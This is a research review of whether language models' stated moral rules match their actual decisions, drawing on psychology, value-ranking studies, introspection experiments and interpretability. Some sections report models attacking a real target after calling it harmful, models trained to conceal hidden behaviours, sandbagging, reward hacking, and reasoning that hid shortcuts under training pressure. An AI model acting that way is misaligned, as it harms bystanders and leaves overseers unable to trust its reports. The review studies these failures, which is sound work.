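Psychologists made this comparison with people first. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested three principles: that harm is worse when it results from acting than from failing to act, when it is a means to a goal than when it is a side effect, and when it involves physical contact. They wrote 18 pairs of scenarios, each pair differing in only one of these respects. In one scenario, Frank pushes a man off a footbridge to stop a boxcar that would kill five people. In the paired scenario, Evan pulls a lever to drop the man, so the only difference is the physical contact.

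The researchers first established which principles people followed. On 17 of the 18 pairs, the average ratings from 332 people differed significantly in the predicted direction. The researchers then showed participants pairs they had judged differently and asked them to justify the difference.

| Response | Action or omission | Contact or no contact | Means or side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a difference that explains the verdicts | 81% | 60% | 32% |
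| Offered a principle that doesn't fit the verdicts | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Was unsure how to justify them | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| Denied any moral difference | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| Blamed a mistake or assumed extra facts | 10% | 32% | 29% |

*Share of 526 justifications. One justification could count in several rows.*

People's verdicts depended on whether harm was a means or a side effect, but fewer than a third of their justifications could account for this. Most people could name physical contact as a factor, but some then rejected it. One participant reported being "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing". People can therefore state a different rule from the one they follow because they can't identify the rule they follow or because they reject it.

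Some of the people who blamed a mistake may have clicked the wrong button. But wrong clicks should be equally common for all three principles, and people gave explanations of this kind after 9 percent of the contact and means pairs they judged, compared with 5 percent of the action pairs.

Cushman and colleagues note that their method is better at showing that people did not reason from a principle than at showing that they did, because someone who names the right principle may have worked it out on seeing the two scenarios side by side. A model that explains its verdicts after reading them may likewise have inferred the principle from the verdicts. The researchers also distinguish knowing a rule from being able to defend it. A person may know that they treat harmful acts as worse than harmful omissions but have no idea why they are worse. An investigator should therefore ask a model which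 difference between two cases mattered before asking why it matters.

### Ranking sixteen values twice

In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a procedure called LitmusValues to compare language models' value rankings. They drew 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and care, from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for their models. To get the stated ranking, they asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,200 questions such as "Which is more important to uphold", covering every pair of values in both orders and five wordings.

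To rank values by the model's choices, the researchers used 3,000 dilemmas in which the model plays an AI system. In one, another AI has manipulated its test results, but exposing this would halt clinical trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled the values that support each action. Each choice counted as a win for the chosen action's values over the other action's values, and the researchers converted the wins into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

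They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between a value's two ranks and $n$ is the number of values. Identical rankings give 1, and exactly reversed ones give −1. The result was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th in their statements and first in their choices, which accounts for about a fifth of the sum of squared differences for each model.

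Neither negative correlation is far enough from zero to show that the models act against what they state, since correlations between unrelated rankings of 16 items have a standard deviation of about 0.26. The models' statements were of almost no use for predicting their choices.

Chiu and colleagues also found that the models' choices were more consistent than their statements. Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.762 for Claude's choices across five types of setting and 0.550 for its statements across the five wordings. For GPT-4o, it was 0.692 and 0.629. The comparison isn't quite even, because the choices were tested across contexts and the statements across wordings, and the two rankings rest on different amounts of data. But this much inconsistency can't explain the gap between the two rankings by itself. If alpha is treated as a measure of reliability, the measured rankings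 would still correlate at about 0.65 if the underlying rankings matched perfectly.

Unclear value words don't seem to explain the mismatch either. When the researchers added a definition of each value to the questions, the stated rankings stayed almost the same, with correlations of 0.976 for GPT-4o and 0.991 for Claude.

The ranking based on choices can also be misleading, because an action labeled "privacy" usually has other features, such as keeping within the law or leaving a system alone. If the models choose the action for one of those features, the choice still counts toward privacy in the ranking. "Privacy first" may therefore be a poor description of the rule these models follow.

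### When the two questions differ

A gap between statements and choices is evidence of inconsistency only if both concern the same thing. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions, each with ten paraphrases, and paired each one with several concrete scenarios. If $A$ is the principle a model favors in the abstract, its deviation is

$$D=\big|P(A\mid\text{context})-P(A)\big|$$

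where $P(A)$ is how often the model endorses the principle in general and $P(A\mid\text{context})$ is how often its choices in the scenarios agree with it. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For example, a model that always endorsed a principle in the abstract and had GPT-4.1's average deviation would act on it about 63 percent of the time.

In some pairs, however, the general question and the scenario don't measure the same thing. One general question is whether people prioritize looks over money in choosing a partner. In the matching scenario, the model plays Peter, an attractive man earning $80,000, and chooses between two women. Its answer to the general question is a prediction about people, while its choice in the scenario is a role-played preference. Another general question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes in occupational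 roles. In the matching scenario, a nurse walks into the room and the model must fill in "she" or "he", with no neutral option.

Even a well-matched pair can produce a deviation if a single rule gives different verdicts as the numbers change, as in the trolley problems. Gu and colleagues asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then used scenarios in which a car could save five pedestrians by hitting one or two other people. Suppose a model follows the rule "sacrifice people only to save at least twice as many". Its answer to the general question will always be yes. If the scenarios have the car hit one, two, three or four people, the model will choose to swerve only in the first two, so $D$ is 0.5 even though all its answers follow the same rule.

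*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) measured how much models' answers depend on which question they are asked. The researchers gave six models scenarios in which someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. The offense had four levels of severity, and the offender ranged from a stranger to a family member of the witness. The researchers asked whether it is right to report the offense, whether people report it, and "Do you report it in that situation?" They used 432 prompts for each question and ran every prompt three times.

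The models called reporting right at median rates above 90 percent and said they would report in over 90 percent of cases on average. They predicted that people would report in only about half the cases, and in fewer when the offender was close to the witness. In one case about a best friend caught burgling a house, o3-mini said reporting was right because personal relationships shouldn't outweigh it, then predicted that people would stay silent out of loyalty.

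An investigator who used the second question to find the models' stated rule would conclude that they put loyalty above justice much of the time, while the first and third questions would suggest the opposite. What the models called right agreed with what they said they would do, but this isn't evidence of what they would actually do, because "Do you report it?" only elicits a statement and no model had to report anyone. The researchers suggest that training after pretraining may push models toward answers about what one should do, which could make the third question little more than a repeat of the first.

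### How much of the gap comes from forced choices?

Both LitmusValues and *Alignment Revisited* forced models to choose, so a weak or missing preference counted as much as a firm one. Mahajan and colleagues repeated the LitmusValues comparison with their 24 models and varied whether the models could give neutral answers such as "depends". They left these neutral answers out of the rankings.

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
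|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The rise from 0.2 to 0.7 shows that, at least for Llama, much of the original gap came from forcing answers to the abstract questions. Leaving out answers at random would make a ranking noisier and should lower the correlation. The correlation rose instead, so the answers that models gave only when forced to choose must have predicted their decisions less well than the rest. Those answers could still have been consistent across wordings, because a model can break ties the same way every time, for instance by naming whichever word sounds more ethical, without the answer reflecting any priority.

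The low correlations in the last row are weak evidence of a gap because some of the smaller Mistral models answered nearly every dilemma neutrally, which left too few choices for a complete ranking. Forcing a choice instead of allowing "depends" is also easier to defend in the dilemmas than in the abstract questions, because an AI system that discovers falsified results has to either report them or not.

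A correlation of 0.7 still leaves about half of the variation in one ranking unexplained by the other. Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking in its system prompt while it answered the dilemmas. This should have helped if the gap arose because a model overlooked its priorities in a detailed story. A few small models improved modestly, but many did worse, including all the Claude models. Sixteen ranked values may be too many to apply, since earlier work found a larger improvement with three values than with six.

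In the middle condition, the statements of more capable models tended to match their choices more closely. The correlation between capability score and match was 0.58 across the 16 models with a published score. So the near-zero figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet shouldn't be taken as typical of how well models can describe their priorities when they are free to say they have none.

"Depends" may also be the most accurate answer a model can give. The investigator can then ask what it depends on. If the model says that privacy matters more when the data is medical, the investigator can test that claim by changing only the type of data.

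### Reasons given with a decision

An investigator can avoid abstract questions by having the model explain each decision as it makes it. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) had GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 decide whether to launch systems in fields such as healthcare and cybersecurity. Before launching, a model could inspect evidence of a possible safety problem, but it usually lost points for doing so. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and a canceled one earned nothing. With each decision, the model explained its reasoning in three to five sentences.

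Nearly all the rationales calculated expected value, whatever the decision. Yet Opus inspected the evidence in 96 percent of runs and o3 in 48 percent, so "maximize the expected score" does not distinguish two models with very different policies. However, the classifier applied this coarse label to any rationale that compared benefits and drawbacks, and every prompt supplied numbers to compare.

Tafveez then changed one factor at a time in selected cases and recorded the new decision and whether the new rationale mentioned that factor.

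| Change | Decision changed | Rationale mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection becomes free | 91–100% | 97–100% |
| The possible problem becomes more severe | 79–100% | 84–100% |
| A named report may exist, instead of scattered records | 48–80% | 20–68% |
| The problem's probability rises to 70% (Sonnet 4.6 only) | 30% | 92–97% |

*Ranges cover the four models. The cases were ones in which the change could plausibly matter, so the rates do not apply to decisions in general.*

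The rationales were accurate about cost and severity. They often left out how the prompt presented the evidence, although altering the presentation changed about half or more of the selected decisions. This is the clearest mismatch in the study, but a changed number is easier to mention than a changed description. Altering the presentation also required rewording the information about probability and severity, so presentation may not be the whole cause of the changed decisions.

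Probability looks like the reverse problem, a reason that models cite but don't act on. But a model that really was maximizing its score could produce the same pattern. Let $p$ be the probability of a problem, $f$ the chance that an undetected problem makes the launch fail, and $c$ the cost of inspecting. Launching without a look earns $100-250pf$ points on average. Inspecting, and canceling if there is a problem, earns $100-100p-c$. Inspecting is therefore better when

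$$p\,(250f-100)>c$$

If a problem always causes failure, raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.7 raises the left side from 15 to 105, which should change the decision when inspecting costs 30 or 60 points. If a problem causes failure 40 percent of the time or less, the left side is never above zero and inspecting isn't worthwhile at any probability. (This ignores the option of fixing part of the problem.) The models skipped inspection most often when the possible problem was minor, so a rationale could cite probability correctly even if the decision didn't change with it. To show that the rationale is wrong, an investigator needs cases where the calculation it describes requires a different decision.

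### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the UK institute's security incident and compared what the model said with what it did at the same point in the task. They started from the summary of earlier work that Claude Mythos 5 had available just before the attack, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with simulated responses to everything it did, or asked it directly about the target and the limits of its task.

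With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would do harm and was out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An explicit prohibition changed its behavior far more than evidence of harm did. "Finish the task by any means not expressly forbidden" fits this pattern better than "do not harm real people", though the three attacks made despite the prohibition broke both rules.

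Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers instead asked only whether the target was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in three models. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, may have held back partly because its reasoning showed more suspicion that it was in an alignment test.

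The objection about forced choices is much weaker here, because the statement and the action concern the same target, the model has the same information both times, and it doesn't have to attack. But a direct question about harm brings up the subject, while a model in the middle of a task has to think of it unprompted. Depending on the model, 11 to 57 percent of runs with an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they had too little information about the training to test this.

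A much simpler task shows the same kind of disconnect. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small maze with a key and a locked door. In three cases chosen as illustrations, the model walked into a wall but, when asked separately, correctly reported that the way was blocked. The researchers also analyzed 3,194 moves. They used the model's internal activity to estimate where it believed it was, and its moves to estimate which positions it preferred. On their measure, the average loss from choosing moves that didn't fit those estimates fell from 0.467 to 0.268 when the model reasoned in writing first. The estimates are rough, but they suggest that the model makes some bad moves because it doesn't use information available to it. A harmful action could have the same cause, in which case the model would have stated its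 rule correctly but failed to apply it.

### Telling the explanations apart

A mismatch between statements and decisions has at least four possible explanations, and each predicts a different result when the investigator changes something.

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The questions differ | Ask about the very case the model acts on, with the same options | The mismatch disappears |
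| The model can't identify its own rule | Have it predict its actions in new cases, for several audiences | The predictions are poor for every audience |
| It has learned a standard way of talking | Train copies to follow different rules, then ask each one for its rule | The copies give the same answer |
| It conceals its rule | Change what it believes will follow from an honest answer | It states its rule accurately only when honesty seems safe |

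The investigator should start with the first test, which takes the least effort. It would remove the mismatch over looks and money in *Alignment Revisited*, but it does not remove the one in the replay. If the mismatch remains, the investigator can ask the model the question in the same conversation, immediately before it acts. If the model then behaves as it says it should, it was probably failing to apply a rule it could already state.

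A model may misstate its rule because it lacks information about the rule or because it has learned to give a standard answer. These explanations are harder to separate, because a model that lacks the information may also fall back on the standard answer. The two Dispatch models fit either explanation. Asking a model to predict its own decisions in particular cases helps. If it states the standard rule but correctly predicts its own exceptions, it has information that its general description leaves out. The prediction has to concern an action, preferably one in a long task. A model asked which verdict it would give on the host's remark may just produce the verdict again, in which case a correct prediction is no evidence of self-knowledge. Researchers can also train models to report on themselves more accurately.

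A model can conceal its rule only if it can describe that rule accurately, which the other explanations don't require. Contrastive fine-tuning could test for concealment. Researchers would train one copy of the model on text saying that developers retrain any model that admits to breaking promises, and another on text saying that they retrain only models that hide it. If the copies break promises equally often but only the second admits it, concealment is the best explanation. If both deny it, the result is ambiguous, because a model that can't identify its own rule could also deny breaking promises.

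None of the studies above ran such a test, and checking whether a model mentions a motive can't replace it. Among the models' rationales for skipping the evidence, the classifier in Tafveez's study never found one that amounted to preferring not to know. Tafveez doesn't conclude that the models lacked this motive, since a model that had it but didn't state it would produce the same rationales.

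## Can a model report its own rule accurately?

A model whose statements don't match its decisions may or may not have accurate information about the rule it follows. Researchers can test this by training a model to follow a rule they chose, checking that its decisions follow it, and then asking the model to state the rule.

### Stating a rule learned from examples

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) reports an early version of this test, from work mostly finished by June 2023. It used 29 types of rule for labeling strings of five words true or false, such as "contains the word 'lizard'" or "contains a digit". In one task, a model saw labeled strings in its prompt and had to label a new one. In another, it saw the same kind of examples and had to state the rule, either in its own words or by choosing between two descriptions.

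The researchers first had to establish which rule a model was following. If every example of "contains the word 'dog'" has the word in lower case, nobody can tell whether "DOG" counts. They therefore added 15 kinds of altered strings to serve as contested cases. They counted an unexpected stated rule as correct if it predicted the model's labels on a wide range of strings. Sherburn and colleagues admit that even a perfect labeling score doesn't rule out every rival rule. A model might follow "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", and a test would reveal this only if it included the made-up word.

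They then tested each model on the three rules it applied best.

| Model | Chooses the right description (chance is 50%) | States the rule in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3 | About chance | 1% |
| GPT-3 | About chance | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 72% |

GPT-4's score is not evidence of self-knowledge, because the labeled examples were in the prompt. A person who knew nothing about GPT-4 could have worked out the rule from them.

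The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 until it labeled more than 90 percent of both ordinary and altered strings correctly for ten of the rules. In 200 attempts, it never stated the rule correctly. After further training on correct explanations, it still never stated the rule correctly for seven of the ten rules, and it did so more than 15 percent of the time for only one. The prompts still contained 32 labeled examples, so GPT-3 could have worked out the rule from those without knowing anything about itself.

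### Preferences nobody could guess

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, designed a test in which the examples are no longer in view when the model gives its report:

1. They invented 100 decision-makers, each of whom always chooses between two options of the same kind. Macbeth chooses between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differ on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height.
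2. For each character they drew five random weights $\omega_i$ between −100 and +100. The character picks the option with the higher total $\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i o_i$, where $o_i$ is the option's normalized value on attribute $i$.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The weights never appeared in the training data.
4. They had each model make 50 new choices per character, and used logistic regression to estimate the weights that drove those choices.
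5. In fresh conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute, and averaged its answers to ten such questions.

Random weights matter because a model can often describe its preferences correctly by guessing. If it says it prefers a larger condo, it will probably be right, since most people do and it learned from their writing. With random weights, Macbeth is as likely to want a cramped condo with low ceilings as a spacious one. A model that had only partly learned the weights might still keep some ordinary preferences and describe those correctly by guessing. Plunkett and colleagues checked for this by asking the original models the same questions before fine-tuning.

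| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights driving the choices, with the random weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Original model's reports, with the weights driving the fine-tuned model's choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Fine-tuned model's reports, with the weights driving its choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' reports were nearly useless, so common sense can't explain the 0.54 and 0.50. For the last row, the researchers trained the models to report the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers.

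These correlations are far from perfect. If the weights were normally distributed around zero, a report would match the direction of a preference about two times in three at a correlation of 0.54, and about three times in four at 0.74. People do about as well as the trained models. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues found in studies of human decisions was about 0.80.

Training on accurate reports also made the models' reports more accurate for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not implanted. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is closer to what an investigator of a finished chatbot needs, but it's harder to interpret, because common sense could shape both a model's choice of cereal for Jean Valjean and its description of that choice.

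The same design could implant a moral rule. The attributes would be falsehood, false belief and harm, and a model following R1 (no false statements) would put all its weight on falsehood. But the question in step 5 names the attributes, so the model only has to supply the weights. A model following R4 (no gaining from a false belief one has caused) couldn't report that gain matters, because gain isn't one of the attributes. An open question avoids this problem, though even GPT-4 was worse at stating a rule in its own words than at choosing one.

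### Introspection or a stored description?

Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models were introspecting. Fine-tuning may have taught a model to choose low ceilings for Macbeth and, as a side effect, to state that Macbeth likes low ceilings. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make a similar point in *Can LLMs Introspect?* They say the experiment controls well against guessing from the input, but that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring a decision as the model makes it.

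On one account, introspection in a strong sense requires both privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access means that the model's report depends on its internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone. Second-order computation means that the model represents something about its own representations, such as "I produced this answer by guessing".

Singh and colleagues' own experiments concern other tests. In one, models had to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' activations, the numbers a network produces as it processes text. The texts were short descriptions of actions, some of which violated ethical norms. Simple classifiers did at least as well as the models using only the input words, without the deeper activations from which the labels came. When the researchers broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the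 texts, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level they would reach by always giving the most common label. The models had probably been judging the actions rather than reporting on themselves.

Singh and colleagues also examined the best-known positive result, from Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Lindsey injected the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, into Claude models while asking whether they detected an injected thought. At the right layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. Singh and colleagues objected that an injection also puts a model in an unusual state, so a model that detects anything odd would pass. They added trials that left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B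 and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced the basic result, often reported these prompts as injections. They couldn't reliably tell the two apart even when "altered prompt" was one of the answers. This doesn't settle the matter for Claude, because outside researchers can't edit its activations.

An investigator only needs a model's report of its rule to be accurate and to change when the rule changes. This doesn't require strong introspection. Lindsey calls the second property grounding, meaning that the description depends causally on the state it describes. A stored description is a problem only if it can stop matching the model's decisions. For example, a woman who has told people for years that she hates olives may keep saying so after she has started eating them. Similarly, the Dispatch model switched to the cheapest crews without changing how it described the Charter.

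### Do decisions and reports depend on the same parts?

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for grounding inside the network. They repeated the experiment with the random weights on Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. They trained the model only on choices, never on reports, and stored everything it learned in an adapter, a small set of added parameters that leaves the original ones unchanged.

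The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices accurately. After 1,000 training steps, the weights driving its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the weights driving its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The four smaller models chose about as well by the end of training but never gave accurate reports, and for two of them, the reports correlated negatively with their choices. Following a rule well is therefore weak evidence that a model can report it.

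The researchers next removed the adapter from successive layers of the network to see when the choices and reports stopped matching the intended weights. This happened five or six layers earlier in the later checkpoint than in the first, which suggests that the preferences had moved to earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that a model can describe a preference only if it is available before the layers that put things into words. A second experiment supports this. A 14-billion-parameter model that reported poorly after training on all 40 layers did much better when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

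They then tested whether deciding and reporting rely on the same components. On top of each checkpoint, they trained small adapters for single new characters, which gave 32 matched pairs. One member of each pair reported accurately and the other did not, though both chose well. For each adapter, they estimated how much every component contributed to deciding, $a$, and to reporting, $b$, and computed the cosine similarity:

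$$S=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

$S$ is 1 if the components contribute in the same proportions to both tasks, and 0 if their contributions to the two tasks are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 in the accurate group and 0.08 in the inaccurate group. In the accurate group, contributions to both tasks peaked at layer 38. In the inaccurate group, contributions to reporting peaked at layer 38 and contributions to deciding peaked at layer 49, so the reports seem to have come from a different part of the network than the one that produced the choices.

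Because these contributions are estimates, the researchers also tested them directly by switching on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Models that reported their rule accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

This is good evidence that an accurate report can share a cause with the decision it describes. It doesn't meet the stricter standard of Singh and colleagues, because a model can use one stored preference for both tasks without representing anything about itself. The measure also can't certify an individual model, because the two groups' scores overlap and a model with a low score may still report accurately by some other route, which Atkinson and colleagues call being a "correct confabulator". All the models that reported accurately in this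 comparison were also built on the later checkpoint, so some of the difference could come from other effects of longer training.

### Training a model to confess

Most models an investigator wants to examine have no implanted weights to check their reports against. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to train a general ability to self-report using models whose behavior was known, then apply it to models whose behavior wasn't. They made several hundred copies of Llama 3.3 70B with known behaviors. Some followed a simple decision rule, such as always buying the cheapest home, and others misbehaved only when a prompt contained a trigger. The researchers then trained a single adapter that could be added to any of these copies to make it describe its own behavior. A second round of training favored accurate descriptions over invented ones.

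Researchers tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviors, such as covertly promoting a country's interests, and were further trained not to admit them. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. When the agent used the adapter, at least one guess was right 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool. The adapter itself produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

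The gain over the next-best tool is modest, and the adapter tends to report some behaviors from its own training even when a model has none of them. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to two models that deliberately underperform on tests, 33 percent of the answers mentioned some behavior of that kind, but so did 15.8 percent of the answers from models that don't underperform. One such answer therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is deliberately underperforming, which would raise a suspicion of 50 percent to 68 percent.

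One model was trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which gave it 52 separate habits that all served the single aim of scoring well. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of these habits across 100 questions, compared with 2 without it, but it never reported the aim. This may be because the adapter had learned to describe one behavior per model. Similarly, a model in the speech example might report that it won't misstate closing times or the condition of a car's brakes, but never mention a rule about falsehood. The investigator would learn more of the model's verdicts but would still have to infer the rule.

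The adapter was also worse at finding behaviors that were already in the starting model. It described these behaviors in 8 to 10 percent of its answers, compared with 22 to 26 percent for behaviors the researchers implanted after training the adapter. This makes the adapter less useful for finding out which rule a chatbot learned from its original training rather than from a later modification.

### When training changes the written reasoning

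Many recent models reason in writing before they answer, and this text can look like a report made during the decision. The text is useful as evidence only if training has not rewarded the model for leaving things out.

Google described a case where this went wrong in Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) and in the longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to such shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.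 In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant.

An investigator who counted mentions would have concluded that the model was cheating less than half as often, when it was probably cheating more. The effect on a single case is easy to calculate. Suppose there is an even chance that the model took a shortcut, and that it never mentions one it didn't take. If its reasoning mentions no shortcut, the probability that it took one anyway is

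$$\frac{0.5\times0.112}{0.5\times0.112+0.5}\approx 0.10$$

at the start of training. With 0.364 in place of 0.112, it is 0.27. An admission is as informative as before, and the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, but silence has become much weaker evidence of good conduct.

The same problem affects answers to direct questions. Plunkett and colleagues could train for accuracy because they knew the weights. A developer who doesn't know which rule a model follows can only reward the answer the model ought to give, such as "I never mislead people". A model trained this way will probably give that answer whether it follows R1, R2 (no causing false beliefs) or R3 (no causing harm).

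### A report as a hypothesis

Plunkett and colleagues suggest treating self-reports as hypotheses for researchers to investigate. This is useful in the search for a rule because the table of rival rules contains only the ones someone has put in it. A model's report may include a rule the investigator missed, and the investigator can discard a false report after a few tests. The report is most likely to help when the model has learned to report accurately on other rules and has had no training that favors a particular answer. It also has to be specific enough to apply to new cases.

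Suppose a model has forbidden both the seller's lie about the brakes and the host's remark about the cake, which makes R2 the leading candidate. When asked why, the model answers that people shouldn't profit from a mistake they have caused, which is R4. The investigator adds R4 to the table and, in a new conversation, asks about the friend who hides a surprise party with a true remark, which R2 forbids and R4 allows. If the model's verdicts depart from its rule 10 percent of the time, "allow" favors R4 by 9 to 1 and "forbid" favors R2 by 9 to 1, regardless of the explanation the model gave.

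## Can the rule be read from the model's internal representations?

Anyone with access to a model's parameters can examine the computation that produces its verdicts instead of relying on its self-report. Researchers have found that language models represent moral distinctions internally, and have changed the models' verdicts by altering those representations, but neither result is enough to tell which of several rival rules a model follows.

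### Probes, steering and features

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every input token. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, has 28 layers, each producing 3,584 activations per token. A single activation seldom has one clear meaning, so researchers usually look for directions, which are weighted combinations of many activations.

A probe is a simple classifier that finds such a direction. To build one for falsehood, the investigator collects the activations $x$ for many true and false statements and fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ in

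$$P(\text{false}\mid x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The probe has to be tested on new statements. With 3,584 numbers per statement, a linear probe can perfectly separate almost any 720 statements, even if someone labels them at random. The new statements should also use new wording, and the investigator should compare the probe with a plain keyword search, since the probe may only have learned to detect the word "lie".

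Steering tests whether a direction affects the output. While the model is running, the investigator replaces the activations $h$ at some layer with

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

where $v$ is a direction of length 1 and $\alpha$ is the strength. Any large disturbance can change an answer, so the investigator also needs to try random directions at the same strength and check that the model still handles unrelated questions. Ablation removes a direction to see whether the model needs it. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another.

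Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder can find features the investigator didn't think to look for. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. A language model then labels each feature based on example texts that activate it, so the label is only a guess.

### Representing a distinction, using it and following a rule

A probe that detects falsehood very reliably in a model that judges speech shows that the model represents the difference between true and false statements, but not that it follows R1 (no false statements). A model that follows R3 (no causing harm) also needs to represent that the seller's statement about the brakes is false in order to predict the crash. As the grammar experiments with RoBERTa showed, a model can represent a feature and still follow a rule that ignores it.

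If steering along the falsehood direction also changes the verdict, then the distinction affects the verdict. But this could also happen under R3, because a false statement about brakes is more dangerous than a true one. To identify the rule, the investigator has to steer the model on contested cases, where the rules predict different changes.

| Intervention | R1 (no false statements) | R2 (no causing false beliefs) | R3 (no causing harm) |
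|---|---|---|---|
| Case E: make the woman's real address seem false | allow → forbid | allow → forbid | forbid → allow |
| Case D: make "the traffic took a thousand years" seem true | forbid → allow | still allow | still allow |

In case E, a false address would mislead the stalker and protect the woman, so R3 predicts the opposite change from R1 and R2. The test assumes that steering changes only what the model represents as true, which is hard to guarantee.

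### Rule questions and consequence questions

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, looked for a difference in the model's internal representations between two framings of moral questions. Some questions appealed to a rule, as in "Given the social rule that you should be careful around animals you don't know", and others asked the model to consider the outcomes. The training set had 180 examples of each of the four combinations of framing and correct verdict (permissive or prohibitive), so a probe for the framing couldn't succeed by detecting the verdict.

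Shi then trained one probe for the framing and one for the correct verdict. These are the correlations at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B:

| | With the framing | With the correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Framing direction | 0.899 | 0.025 |
| Verdict direction | 0.022 | 0.856 |

Projections onto the two directions correlated at only 0.030, and the pattern was similar in Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. This is good evidence against a single scale of strictness with rule questions at one end. But the balanced design partly explains the low correlations. When two labels are uncorrelated, a direction's squared correlations with them can't add up to more than 1, so a direction that correlates at 0.899 with the framing can't correlate above 0.44 with the verdict.

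On the ordinary test questions, the verdict probe identified the correct verdict every time, but the model gave it only 61 percent of the time. Either the model represented the correct verdict without using it, or the probe had picked up some regularity in how the questions were built.

In Shi's experiments, steering along the framing direction at a strength of 40 moved the log-odds of answering "acceptable" rather than "unacceptable" by 1.7 on average, compared with 0.8 and 0.6 for random directions. It is less clear whether steering raised or lowered the log-odds. For rule questions with a permissive answer, at the same layer and strength, Shi reports an average shift of +2.03 in one analysis and −1.08 in another. Ablating the two directions had almost no selective effect, so the model doesn't seem to need them to reach its verdicts.

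Shi also wrote ten conflict pairs, in which the two framings call for opposite verdicts on the same scenario. In one, a doctor can give a single dose of medicine to either a child or a 70-year-old who was first on the waiting list. Giving it to the older patient is acceptable under a first-come-first-served rule but unacceptable if the aim is to save the most years of life. Steering raised accuracy on the rule questions from four out of ten to seven. It changed none of the answers to the consequence questions, eight of which were already right.

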